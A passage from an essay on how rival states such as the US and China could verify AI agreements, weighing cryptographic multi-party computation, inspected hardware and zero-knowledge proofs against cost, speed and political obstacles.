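| Repeat a large training run | Impossible in practice |

Hashing appears in the table because comparing two finished hashes is easy, but computing one from secret shares is slow.

Arms control researchers have designed similar small checks. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a system in which a state commits at the start to a complete list of its military sites, then reveals it in stages. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of commitments that covers a warhead's whole life and lets other states challenge earlier entries. States could commit to lists of data centres or AI chips in the same way.

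### Is independence from chip makers worth the cost?

The best argument for MPC is that states can check its security themselves. Both sides can study the protocol, write their own software and choose their own chips. A hidden flaw in a jointly trusted chip, by contrast, could expose both sides' secrets without anyone noticing.

The price could also be acceptable for a few important tests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause frontier AI and finds that cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Running sixty pairs of servers for a day would cost little compared with the benefits of avoiding a dangerous race. But in the model, the time to respond to cheating shrinks as computing power grows. In one example, cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9, so a method that needs years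 of development could come too late.

The argument for inspected hardware is that states need it anyway to know which models the other side runs. Once they have a guarded facility and inspectors, they can run evaluations there at nearly normal speed, including tests that are very slow under MPC. Scher and Thiergart point out that a good evaluation may require fine-tuning the model or examining its internal values, and suggest that inspectors could do this in a jointly trusted data centre.

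Hardware is also much better suited to routine monitoring. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Random sampling makes this realistic. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of detecting a state that misreports 0.1% of its records.

Sampling also helps zero-knowledge proofs. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 answers from a 13-billion-parameter model per day. If every proof succeeded, the other state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all answers broke the rules. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore a stronger alternative to hardware than MPC is for this kind of monitoring, but MPC is better when the other side's test must also stay secret.

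Inspected hardware may still not always be more practical. Tlaie and Farrell expect states to resist foreign inspectors for fear of espionage. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Two states could use MPC to compare totals or chip lists before agreeing on any inspections, but each would have to trust the other's figures.

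MPC could also make a guarded facility safer. If the two states placed their MPC servers there, the visiting state's server would hold only its own questions and random-looking shares of the weights, so a leak from that server would not reveal the weights. The computation would still be slow.

The bigger obstacle may be political. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may get in the way before technical limits do. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that whether both countries get better at building AI safely matters far more than whether they follow the same rules. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises against treating their talks as an arms control negotiation. If the talks stay more limited than that, neither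 country will have much reason to submit its best models to the other's tests, whatever technology protects the models.
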